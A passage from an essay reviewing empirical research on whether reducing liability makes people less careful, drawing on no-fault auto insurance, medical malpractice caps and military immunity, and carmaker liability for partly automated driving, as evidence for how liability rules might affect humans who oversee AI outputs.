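The dispute over no-fault began with a 1982 study by Elisabeth Landes, who found that no-fault increased deaths, most of all in the states with the strictest limits on lawsuits. Zador and Lund repeated the analysis with more years of data, objecting that Landes had ignored changes in drinking ages, speed limits and the size of cars. Accounts of their results differ. Cohen and Dehejia describe them as the opposite of Landes's, while Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, reports that Zador and Lund found no effect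 on the number of fatal accidents. A 1985 study by Kochanowski and Young found no effect.

The US Department of Transportation's *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (Gallo, 1984) compared the change in accident rates in 16 no-fault states with the change in the other 34. The difference in fatal accident rates was about 0.7%, and Gallo concluded that no-fault had no measurable effect. But the test could only detect differences of more than about 7%, so it would probably have missed a 6% increase. RAND's *The Effect of No-Fault Automobile Insurance on Driver Behavior and Automobile Accidents* (Loughran, 2001) is harder to dismiss. According to Ghazal, Loughran compared accident rates and driver care across states between 1971 and 1976 and found no significant effect on either.

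Other researchers found larger effects than Cohen and Dehejia did. In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) allowed for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to adopt no-fault. Ghazal reports that they estimated no-fault raised the fatality rate by 13–14% using one method and about 7% using another. Ghazal also reviews a 1994 study in which Sloan and colleagues estimated that barring a quarter of injury claims from the courts would raise the death rate of drivers over 21 by 18%.

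Studies from outside the United States mostly found effects in the same direction. McEwin compared New Zealand and Australia and estimated that no-fault raised fatal accidents per person by 16%. Quebec barred all lawsuits over road injuries in 1978, and two researchers estimated that this raised fatal accidents by 7% and 9.6%. Quebec overhauled the rest of its car insurance system in the same reform, so other changes may have contributed.

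Ghazal's own study covered seven Canadian provinces and found that no-fault insurance increased fatal accidents by about 5% on average. The rise was 6.29% in Quebec and Manitoba, where injured people can't sue at all, and 4.11% in Saskatchewan, which allowed some lawsuits. Ontario, which also allowed them for serious injuries, had no significant increase. This is better evidence than a single national average, because the effect was largest where the law removed the most liability. But the pattern rests on only four provinces, which differ in many ways besides their insurance rules.

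### An employer's free policy

Weisburd studied employees of a large Israeli company that gave free car insurance to 755 higher-ranked employees, while 290 lower-ranked ones had to buy their own. They all drove private cars, and the benefit didn't depend on how much they drove for work. After an accident, an employee with company cover paid a deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder must pay) of about $120. An employee with a private policy paid a deductible of about $160, plus $80 to $400 in higher premiums.

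The published version, *Identifying moral hazard in car insurance contracts* (2015), found that company cover reduced the cost of an accident by $235 on average. Each $100 reduction raised the probability of an accident by 1.7 percentage points, about a tenth of the average probability of 16.3%. At that rate, the full $235 would add 4 points.

Weisburd's June 2012 draft put the effect at 3.4 to 3.7 points per $100, about twice the published figure. The published figure is the one to use, but since the estimate halved between versions, it probably depends a good deal on how the researcher adjusts for differences between the two groups of employees. Senior staff tend to be older and better educated, which usually means fewer accidents, but they may also work longer hours and drive home tired.

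Weisburd therefore made two further checks in the draft. The first separated accidents with little physical danger from those with a lot. Money had its clearest effect on the less dangerous accidents, where drivers had mainly money to lose. If senior staff were simply worse drivers, they should have had more accidents of both kinds. The second check compared new employees' first period of insurance with later ones. Among those with company cover, accidents became more common over time, which fits the idea that people gradually learn how careless they can be without consequences.

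Neither check deals fully with unreported accidents. The data came from an insurer, so they would not include a scrape that an employee paid a garage to fix without reporting it. Employees with private policies had more reason to do that, especially after small accidents, because reporting one could cost them hundreds of dollars. Jin (2023) makes this criticism of insurance research generally in *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention*, arguing that claims may reflect how often people use their insurance rather than how often they crash.

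### Drivers who kept using their phones

Jin avoided the problem by directly measuring a dangerous habit, holding a phone while driving. A ride-hailing company provided data from its drivers' phones for more than 10 million trips, and software detected when drivers were holding them. In a validation test, more than 99% of the events the software flagged were real, but it missed up to a quarter of real events. Holding the phone for an extra 2.3 metres per mile was associated with a 1% higher accident rate.

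The company chose its drivers' insurance for them. In several states it cut the cover for drivers' own medical bills from $250,000 to the legal minimum, which in some states was zero. Drivers learned by email the night before. The cut raised their expected losses by less than a cent per trip in most of these states, but by more than a dollar in three. Jin compared the affected states with a weighted combination of unaffected ones that had followed a similar trend. Phone use didn't change, even in the three states where expected losses rose most.

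The result was similar for rain, which increased the accident risk from holding a phone by about 39% but reduced phone use by less than 1%. Jin concludes that most drivers weren't weighing the risk at all. The psychologists who doubt that liability can make people much more vigilant would expect this, since a penalty can't influence someone who isn't thinking about it.

A reminder worked much better. The company sent one text to 467 drivers who used their phones heavily and had received passenger complaints. The message said that the app had detected their phone use and that passengers' reports of unsafe driving could lead to suspension. Compared with 512 similar drivers, their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still about 15% lower in the fourth week, the last week Jin reports.

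The text combined a reminder with a threat, so it is hard to know which one worked. Jin argues that it was mainly the reminder, because phone use also fell when drivers were on their way to a pickup and had no passenger to report them, and because harsh acceleration, which can also provoke complaints, didn't change. But the message revealed that the company could detect phone use, so a driver might have feared suspension on any trip. Jin also found a stronger response among drivers who had more to lose from suspension, and takes this as a sign that people respond to incentives once something draws their attention to the risk.

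The study has a more serious limit as a test of liability, because the company covered almost all the harm its drivers did to other people, both before and after the change. The drivers' liability share, α, was therefore always close to zero, and the change affected only their own medical costs. If being liable to other people would have kept them off their phones, that incentive was already gone when Jin started measuring. Jin first circulated the paper in November 2020, and the August 2023 version seems to be the latest.

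### Harm to others and one's own losses

Vendor liability would relieve overseers of a duty to compensate other people. A radiologist who misses a tumour loses nothing physically or financially unless someone holds them responsible. The employees in Weisburd's study and the drivers in Jin's instead faced changes in their own bills, so the studies' conflicting results address a related but different question. The results do suggest that the form of the cost matters, because drivers are more likely to keep in mind a premium that rises after every reported accident than a cut in medical cover they have not yet needed.

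The no-fault laws did reduce liability to others, and most of the research links them to more deaths. The size of the effect is surprising, because insured drivers seldom paid their victims themselves before the laws changed. The laws mainly spared them the lawsuit itself, a higher premium after being found at fault, and perhaps some damages above their policy limit. Insured doctors have similar things to lose. If the 6% effect is real, a small personal stake can affect how carefully people behave, and liability may still work when an insurer pays the damages.

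Vendor liability could also protect overseers from liability more than most no-fault laws protected drivers. Under the American laws, the families of people who die in a crash can usually still sue, so drivers escaped liability mainly for lesser injuries. Those laws could therefore increase deaths only by making drivers less careful in general. A statute that set α at zero for every AI error would remove the overseer's liability in the worst cases too.

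But no-fault laws may have changed behaviour in ways that don't apply to overseers. They limit what drivers can recover for their own injuries, which gives some drivers a reason to be more careful, as with the pilots who could no longer sue aircraft makers. Cohen and Dehejia also counted deaths per person, so their estimate includes any deaths caused by people driving more, whereas a radiologist with a fixed list of scans can't take on more of them.

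Drivers also risk their own lives, which should keep them fairly careful whatever their legal liability. Overseers who are in no danger lack that safeguard, so removing liability could affect them more than drivers, or less if their employers were always going to pay. Deaths and insurance claims can't settle this, because neither measures how attentive anyone was.

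## Do doctors shielded from lawsuits take less care?

Medicine resembles AI oversight more closely than driving does. Doctors are skilled professionals who seldom make serious mistakes, and their patients suffer the injuries, so researchers can study the fear of a lawsuit separately from the fear of getting hurt. American states have also changed doctors' liability at known dates, mostly when malpractice insurance became expensive or hard to buy, so researchers can compare care before and after each change.

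The reform researchers have studied most is a cap on non-economic damages, which limits what a court can award for pain and suffering. Patients can still sue and recover their medical bills and lost earnings. If liability makes doctors careful, preventable injuries should rise after a cap, and one large study found that they did. Research on patients who couldn't sue at all found no such harm, and most other studies have found little or no link between liability and the quality of care.

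### Five states that capped damages

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with hospitals in 26 states that didn't. It measured care using the Patient Safety Indicators, a US health agency's list of largely preventable injuries that researchers can find in hospital billing records. These injuries include an accidental cut during surgery, a lung that collapses because of treatment, and a surgical wound that reopens.

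These injuries became more common after the caps. Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed an early draft for Jotwell, an online law journal, reports a rise of 10–15% across a broad range of these injuries. A later draft put the increase in the share of patients with any such injury at 0.16 percentage points, or about one more injured patient in every 625, according to *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020). Outside childbirth, 62 of the 93 statistical models of non-fatal injuries showed a significant increase. In childbirth, injuries to mothers during deliveries with instruments rose by about 7%, while injuries to babies did not change significantly across the five states.

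Deaths didn't clearly rise. Four of 18 models showed a significant increase, but all four covered single states, and no model that combined states showed one. Zabinski and Black concluded that hospitals and doctors made more mistakes after the caps, but that the mistakes were usually not fatal. They also found that care got worse gradually, which could explain why studies of the period just after a reform missed the change. A gradual decline would fit hospitals slowly spending less on safety, although doctors' habits might also take years to change.

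Billing records miss many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that something else in the five states may have caused the rise. Caps might also change which patients are admitted to hospital. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more patients with lower-risk chest pain where malpractice claims were more common. If doctors stop admitting such patients after a cap, the patients they still admit are sicker on average and more likely to have complications, even if staff are as careful as before. Mello and colleagues call Zabinski and Black's study an outlier but found no obvious weakness in it apart from its focus on a single type of reform.

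### Patients who could not sue

A cap only reduces liability, but the US military had no liability at all for its treatment of some patients. Under a doctrine from a 1950 court ruling, active-duty service members could not sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital. Their families and military retirees could sue over treatment at the same hospital, and all of them, including active-duty members, could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

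Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to separate the effect of immunity from other differences between military and civilian hospitals. Suppose family members' stays cost an average of $10,000 on base and $10,500 off base. Immunity can't explain that $500 gap, because family members can sue in both places. If service members' stays cost an average of $9,500 on base and $10,500 off base, their gap is $1,000, and the extra $500 is the estimated effect of removing their right to sue.

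Patients who chose a military hospital might still have differed from those who didn't, so Frakes and Gruber also studied places where the military had closed a hospital or turned it into a clinic (their appendix lists 15). After a closure, nearby patients were 23% less likely to get inpatient care at any military hospital, so many service members gained a right to sue without choosing it.

Both methods produced similar results. Immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), and patients who couldn't sue had 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients, based on deaths, unplanned readmissions and the same kind of safety indicators that Zabinski and Black used.

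Frakes and Gruber interpret the extra spending on patients who can sue as defensive medicine, care that doctors give or avoid mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. On that view, immune doctors stopped giving care that hadn't helped anyone. But Frakes and Gruber don't consider their results on patients' health conclusive. Serious harm was rare in their data. In about 5 of every 1,000 stays the patient died within 90 days, and about 15 involved a safety incident. A rise as large as the one Zabinski and Black found would add only one or two incidents per 1,000 stays. Service members are also healthier than most patients, which may help them survive a lapse in care. And military doctors are more likely to earn a salary than to be paid for each test.

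Immunity had the opposite effect in childbirth. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) examined about a million births in military families, partly by comparing births to the same mother. Immunity increased caesarean sections by about 4%, again with no measurable harm, according to MIT News' *Moving beyond “defensive medicine”*. Gruber's explanation is that doctors do less when they worry about being sued over something they did. He adds that caesareans effectively pay doctors more, so fear of a lawsuit may usefully limit their number, though pay should matter less to doctors on a salary.

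Liability therefore makes doctors avoid the mistake they expect a patient to sue over, which isn't simply the same as taking more care. Someone overseeing an AI can also make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong output or overriding a correct one, and removing liability could affect them differently.

### Dozens of studies, mostly without an effect

Mello and colleagues searched for every American study since 1990 that compared malpractice risk with the quality of care, and found 37. They counted a result as evidence of deterrence if greater liability was associated with better care. Some studies appear in more than one row.

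| Outcome | Studies | No evidence of deterrence | Some evidence, often limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside childbirth | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety indicators and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

"Some evidence" often means very little evidence. One study in the childbirth row tested 56 models, and liability was associated with better outcomes in two of them. With that many tests, chance alone could easily produce a few positive results. By contrast, another study estimated that doubling a county's malpractice awards per person reduced deaths from all causes by 2%. Mello and colleagues found this surprisingly large, because medical injuries cause only a small share of deaths.

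A count like this can also hide a real effect. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, points out that 21 of the 37 studies measured liability by the number or cost of claims, or by the price of insurance. Careless doctors attract more claims, so if claims also make doctors more careful, the two effects can cancel out and leave no visible link between liability and care. Sage and Underhill think studies of new laws largely avoid this problem, but they suspect that combining minor legal changes with other measures of liability may have pushed the overall result towards no effect.

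A newer review by Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, covers more than 100 pieces of evidence. They similarly find that caps usually reduce doctors' malpractice risk and the amount of care patients receive, without making patients' outcomes worse. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from lower liability, funded the work. The review also reports contrary results, including Zabinski and Black's and a 2012 study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps.

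Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that a study can find no significant effect either because there is none or because its estimate is too imprecise to detect one. They add that few of the studies use recent methods designed for laws that states adopted at different times, and that older methods can give biased estimates of such laws' effects. The papers are also not fully independent of one another, since Frakes co-wrote both military studies, a major study of caps and the review by Mello and colleagues.

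That study of caps is harder to dismiss as imprecise. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. Its estimates of the effect of caps were close to zero on every measure. For hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, the margin of error allowed for uncapped damages reducing deaths by at most about 2%. Zabinski and Black also found no clear effect on deaths. The two studies disagree more directly about injuries to mothers, as Frakes and Jena did not find that caps increased them.

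### Why a cap and immunity might give different answers

The military studies found less harm than Zabinski and Black did, even though immunity removes much more liability than a cap does. If liability protects patients, the military studies should have found more harm. The size of the legal change can't explain the difference, but the way the researchers made their comparisons might.

Service members and their families used the same military hospitals, but only the families could sue. Better nurse training or safer equipment would benefit both groups. Frakes and Gruber's method subtracts anything the two groups share, so it mainly detects differences in how staff treated individual patients. A state cap reduces a hospital's liability for all its patients, so Zabinski and Black could have detected cuts in hospital-wide safety that the military comparison would miss. Both results could be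 correct if liability influences hospitals more than it influences individual doctors.

There are good reasons to expect a cap on damages to have only a weak effect on individual doctors. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims brings no payment. Doctors are insured, and a claim seldom changes their own premium, so most have little money at stake even without a cap. They have more reason to fear the lawsuit itself, which they can still face under a cap.

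Military doctors had even less money at risk. When a family member sues over treatment on base, the defendant is the federal government, so the doctor doesn't pay damages whether or not the patient can sue. The 22% difference in testing therefore suggests that the prospect of a lawsuit can change what doctors do even when someone else would pay. An overseer whose vendor promised to cover any damages, but who could still be sued, might behave more like a doctor treating patients who can sue than one treating patients who can't.

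Doctors may also not notice that the law has changed. Sage and Underhill argue that most doctors know little about their state's malpractice rules and rely on rumours, anecdotes and political messages. *Defensive Medicine: A Case and Review of Its Status and Possible Solutions* reports that 68% of doctors in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensive medicine, compared with 64% in the five with the lowest. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a modest reform does little to change how worried doctors feel. Military immunity is easier to notice because it depends on a patient's status rather than on the details of a statute.

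Sage and Underhill doubt that most errors come from a lack of motivation. Doctors already care about their patients and their reputations, and the threat of blame may weaken those motives or discourage doctors from admitting mistakes. Most American doctors now work for hospitals or large groups, so Sage and Underhill, like Mello and colleagues, favour making the organisation primarily liable. That would help only if hospitals responded by improving staffing and procedures, as some nursing homes seem to do.

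### Changing what the law expects

Caps change how much a negligent doctor has to pay, but not what counts as negligence. Frakes and Jena argue that this is why caps have so little effect. Courts generally judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so the profession largely sets its own standard. A doctor who follows custom has little to fear with or without a cap, except that a court might misjudge what the custom is.

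Several states switched from judging doctors by local practice to judging them by national practice. Frakes and Jena found that care improved substantially in places where the switch raised the standard because local care had been below the national level. They found no evidence that care got worse in places where the switch lowered the standard.

This is some of the best evidence against the claim that relieving overseers of liability makes them careless. Doctors who already did more than the law required kept doing so when it required less. But they were still liable for falling below the new standard, so the result doesn't show what they would have done with no liability. It also suggests that telling overseers exactly what they must check could matter more than changing how much they pay when they miss something.

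Another reform, closer to the question about vendors, changed how defendants divide the loss. Under joint and several liability, a patient can collect the full award from any one defendant. Many states have limited this rule, so defendants there pay more nearly in proportion to their fault. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results showing better childbirth outcomes after such limits, three showing no effect and none showing worse outcomes. However, Mello and colleagues report one exception, an increase in deaths among white infants in one of two models.

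Mello and colleagues treat the improvements as evidence against deterrence, because the limits reduce what a patient can collect from any one defendant. But the improvements could equally support deterrence, because a doctor who can't count on a richer defendant to pay has more at stake and may take more care. In the radiologist's case, a vendor that paid for every error would be that richer defendant. This interpretation of the improvements is uncertain, because doctors' insurers would pay most of the extra cost and the evidence comes only from childbirth.

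### Which outcome resembles a missed AI error?

A radiologist who approves a wrong reading has failed to notice something. Zabinski and Black's non-fatal events are the nearest match among the injuries these studies counted, because they are rare and staff can often prevent them by paying attention. But a punctured organ usually becomes obvious during the hospital stay and is recorded, while a missed tumour leaves nothing in the billing records to show that anyone made a mistake.

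Deaths are a worse measure of how careful doctors are. The military study followed patients for at most a year, and a cancer that a doctor overlooks may take longer than that to kill. Many patients also die for reasons unrelated to how carefully anyone looked.

Cancer screening is closer in subject, and Frakes and Jena included it partly because patients often sue over missed cancers. They found no effect of damage caps on screening rates. An earlier study that Mello and colleagues describe found that older women had more mammograms where average malpractice payments were higher, but not where claims were more frequent or insurance cost more. Both studies measured how many people had a scan, not how well radiologists read the scans.

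Of the behaviours studied in this research, diagnostic testing is the closest to checking, since a doctor orders a test to find a problem that may not be there. Mello and colleagues left out most studies of testing on the grounds that doctors already order too many tests, so their mostly negative findings don't cover the behaviour most like checking an AI's output. The evidence from state reforms is mixed. One study found that doctors ordered fewer X-rays and similar scans after states capped damages, while another found that spending on imaging rose. Studies of individual states found no effect from caps or from rules that made negligence harder to prove.

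Only the military study covered full immunity, under which testing fell by about a fifth with no measurable harm to patients. Whether overseers could also check less without causing harm depends on how often their checks catch errors.

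## Do drivers watch the road less when the maker accepts liability?

Like the radiologist, a person in a partly automated car has to notice the occasional mistakes of software that does most of the work. Cameras can record where that person looks, which measures vigilance more directly than deaths, insurance claims or the number of tests a doctor orders. Researchers have found that many drivers become less attentive as they get used to the automation, even though they would still be liable for a crash. Some carmakers have agreed to pay for certain crashes, but nobody seems to have measured drivers' attention before and after such a change.

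### Supervising the car or looking away

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that never needs a human driver). A Level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist are both Level 2. A Level 3 system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away but must take over when the car signals them to.

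The levels also roughly indicate who is liable. S&P Global (2026) reports that UN rules for advanced Level 2 systems leave responsibility with the driver, while manufacturers assume liability when a Level 3 system is active. The maker of a Level 2 system can still be liable for a defect. Level 3 is rare. UN rules now allow it at up to 130 km/h, but each country has to adopt them in its own law, and by April 2026 only a few, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, had done so.

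At Level 2, a carmaker can automate more and more of the driving and still leave most of the liability with the driver, provided it tells the driver to keep watching the road. This gives carmakers a reason to stay at that level. Fortune (2021) reported that executives worried about product liability preferred to keep improving their driver assistance systems.

### Drivers who stay liable

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and MIT lent Volvos with Pilot Assist to 29 drivers in the Boston area for four weeks each. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed video from about 139 hours of highway driving to record how often drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone, pressed buttons or did other things that needed their eyes and a hand. The table shows the percentage of driving time they spent distracted, grouped by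 software version because Volvo updated the software twice during the study.

| Drivers | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist on | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either update (10) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

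In the first two weeks, the first 20 drivers were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. From the start, the final nine drivers were distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as often as when they drove manually.

The evidence is weaker than these percentages make it seem. In the last two weeks, the first ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a total of about an hour, and the next ten for about 36 minutes. Reagan and colleagues compared Pilot Assist with manual driving six times on this overall measure. Only two comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, though in both, drivers were more distracted with Pilot Assist.

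IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary for the public, reports that all three groups were distracted more often with the system on. But if the percentages are weighted by hours driven, over the whole month the first ten drivers were distracted about 11% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14% without it. The next ten were distracted 11% of the time with it and 12% without it.

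The final nine drivers received the most forceful attention warnings, yet they were the most distracted. They also drove more on highways, and their training emphasised the benefits of Pilot Assist, while earlier drivers heard more about its limits. The study can't separate the effects of these differences. If the training mattered, it affected drivers' vigilance without changing their liability.

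Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, also followed people who were new to Level 2 systems. At first, these drivers paid more attention to their surroundings with the automation on than off. After six to eight weeks, their attention with the automation on had fallen significantly on the simpler highway. Brain recordings showed no matching drop in engagement, so the result depends partly on how researchers measure attention.

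Warnings change what drivers do, though not always as designers intend. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot measured attention by sensing whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. If it sensed nothing, it showed a silent message, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out for the rest of the trip.

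Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, roughly one every three miles, according to IIHS. In about half of these cases the driver had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough, so a warning doesn't prove inattention. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial warnings rose by 26%, while the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the car before its warnings escalated. They also looked away and did other things more often in the seconds around each warning.

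The threat of a lockout therefore seems to have worked, but drivers responded by nudging the wheel, because that was what the sensor measured. A lawsuit is a much larger penalty, but it is much less likely and comes years later.

In these studies, the law made the driver responsible whether the automation was on or off, so a shift of liability can't explain the difference between driving with and without it. The drivers had borrowed the cars, so a dent may have cost them less than it would cost an owner, but that was also true in both cases. This supports the view that complacency can reduce vigilance even without moral hazard. Liability may still matter, since the same drivers might have been even less attentive if someone else had agreed to pay for a crash.

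Some drivers may also misunderstand their role. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey of regular users of three Level 2 systems. People who believe the car drives itself may relax as much as people whose liability has actually shifted to the maker.

### Why Level 3 is a poor test

Mercedes-Benz, the best-known carmaker to accept liability, promised to take legal responsibility for the car whenever Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, was active. Drivers almost certainly watched the road less when using it. But Mercedes also gave them permission to look away when it accepted liability, so nobody could tell which had changed their behaviour.

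Suppose a camera found that drivers watched the road 80% of the time in a Level 2 car and 20% of the time with Drive Pilot. Permission to look away could explain the whole drop, even if the maker's liability had no effect. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) notes that people often turn to other tasks in cars that don't need continuous supervision, which is much of these cars' appeal.

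A fairer measure would be how well drivers take over when the car prompts them, since that is still their job. Even then, a driver may respond slowly because they were absorbed in a book, rather than because the maker would pay for a crash. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare two groups of drivers who are both allowed to look away, where only one group is liable for crashes.

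Few Americans had the chance to use Drive Pilot. It went on sale in December 2023 in only two states, California and Nevada, and worked in heavy daytime traffic on certain freeways. Fortune reported in April 2024 that California's records showed a single sale. Mercedes temporarily scrapped the system in January 2026 (Dnistran, *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*).

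EVMagz, citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, attributes the decision to high costs, technical complexity and limited demand. WardsAuto adds that Mercedes found it hard to certify a Level 3 system state by state, and that it is developing a successor for speeds up to 81 mph. Neither account mentions the cost of accepting liability. But the replacement, which Mercedes markets as "Level 2++", can handle some city driving and makes the driver legally responsible again.

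### BYD pays, but the driver must still watch

In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from failures of its automated parking system. Insurance-Canada.ca's *China’s BYD takes on liability for its new Level-4 autonomous parking system* (2025) reports that the promise covers repairs, damage to other people's property and injuries. In May 2026 BYD extended the promise to a Level 2 system that drives on city streets. BYD (2026) offers this cover for one year to new buyers in China and to existing owners who upgrade to the latest software.

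BYD's city promise would be a much better test than Drive Pilot, because BYD takes on the loss while the driver must still watch the road. Chinese official guidance still makes the driver legally responsible at Level 2, according to Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* (2026), so the promise is an indemnity and doesn't change the law. BYD sets no limit on what it will pay, and a claim doesn't raise the owner's premium the next year. Since ordinary insurance would already have covered much of the cost of a crash, the promise may matter to drivers mainly because it spares them the higher premium.

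Drivers get the cover only if they use the system correctly. They must first pass a knowledge test in BYD's app, and after a crash BYD inspects the car to decide whether the system or the driver was at fault. If the driver was at fault, the ordinary insurance process applies. Shavell's analysis of insurance implies that full cover need not make people less careful if the insurer can observe how much care they take. A carmaker that can examine the car is better placed to observe this than most vendors.

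The first claim suggests the conditions may not be very strict. The day after the launch, a car using the city system in Shenzhen scraped the one in front. The owner braked only during the collision, and BYD agreed to pay within 24 hours. Gasgoo doesn't report where the owner was looking, and BYD might investigate a serious crash more closely. But if drivers can react that late and still receive full cover, they have less reason to watch the road.

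BYD has released figures on how often drivers use its systems, but not on how attentive they are. China Daily reports that use of the parking feature rose from 21% to 93% after the 2025 promise, while accident rates stayed close to zero. These are BYD's own figures, and better software or more familiarity could explain part of the rise. Drivers who use the feature more often may supervise each manoeuvre as carefully as before, but they will have more chances to miss an error.

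BYD's promise excludes its highway system, so researchers could compare how the same drivers' attention changed on highways and in cities after the cover began. They would have to account for the software upgrade that came with the promise. The end of the one-year cover could be a cleaner test, because drivers would bear the loss again while the software stayed the same, unless BYD renewed the promise or released another update.

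*BYD gains safety-management certification ahead of China’s mandatory L2 standard* (Monika, 2026) describes China's forthcoming mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. The standard could complicate either comparison if it changes how cars monitor drivers. Xpeng, another Chinese carmaker, sells a similar promise by subscription and caps it at 1 million yuan, according to EVMagz. A study of Xpeng's customers would be harder to interpret because riskier drivers might be more likely to subscribe.

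### Immunity in Britain and a verdict in Florida

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits in a position to drive while an approved system drives. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as careless driving. They must still be fit to drive, and they lose the immunity if they don't respond to a request to take over within the time allowed.

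The immunity concerns criminal law. Compensation falls under a separate 2018 law, which requires the car's insurer to pay people hurt while an automated car is driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. In 2025 the government aimed to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no private driver has the immunity yet, so its effect on how closely drivers watch the road can't be measured.

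Once the scheme starts, it will have the same weakness as evidence that Drive Pilot has, because users will gain immunity and permission to look away at the same time. A better test would compare how quickly drivers of the same Level 3 car respond when it signals them to take over, in Britain and in a country that also allows them to look away but gives them less protection.

In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, a Level 2 system, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

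That put the driver's liability share, α, at about 0.67. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which courts use to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla argues that a pretrial agreement limits its total to $172 million, but the plaintiffs disagree (Michigan Public, 2025).

Punitive damages don't fit the economic model of a doctor and a vendor, in which each dollar the vendor pays is one the user doesn't have to pay. They added $200 million to what Tesla owed without reducing the driver's share of the compensation. A penalty like this could make a vendor more careful without giving users a reason to relax.

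The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's business coalition asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. The Chamber lists the case as pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

The verdict came six years after the crash, so it can't have influenced how McGee drove. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Tesla drivers' attention before and after the August 2025 verdict. Such a comparison would be a weak test of moral hazard anyway, because drivers who followed the news would have learned that the jury put two-thirds of the blame on McGee.

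### A simulation of mixed traffic

Without measurements, some researchers have used models. Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, simulated roads that human drivers share with fully driverless cars. The manufacturer decides how much to spend on sensors, which determines how careful its cars are. Human drivers then decide how careful to be, weighing the effort against their share of the expected loss from a crash. When a human-driven car and a driverless one collide, the human's share is:

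α = (k/H) / (k/H + 1/A)

H is the human's level of care, A is the driverless car's, and k is how strictly the law treats humans compared with the manufacturer. If the human takes half as much care as the car (H = 1, A = 2) and the law treats the human and the manufacturer equally (k = 1), the human bears two-thirds of the loss. The human's share falls to about 29% if k is 0.2 and rises to about 91% if k is 5.

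In the main simulation, where k is 1, the manufacturer faces more crash losses as driverless cars become more common, so it buys better sensors. Human drivers respond by taking less care when they meet a driverless car. Once about 70% of cars are driverless, the manufacturer cuts back slightly on sensors and humans become a little more careful. The total crash rate still falls as driverless cars spread, because the driverless cars' greater safety outweighs the human drivers' carelessness.

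In this part of the simulation the legal rule stays the same, and the drivers are mostly reacting to a safer road, like the doctor who checks less because the AI has become more accurate. Di and colleagues nevertheless call the drivers' response moral hazard.

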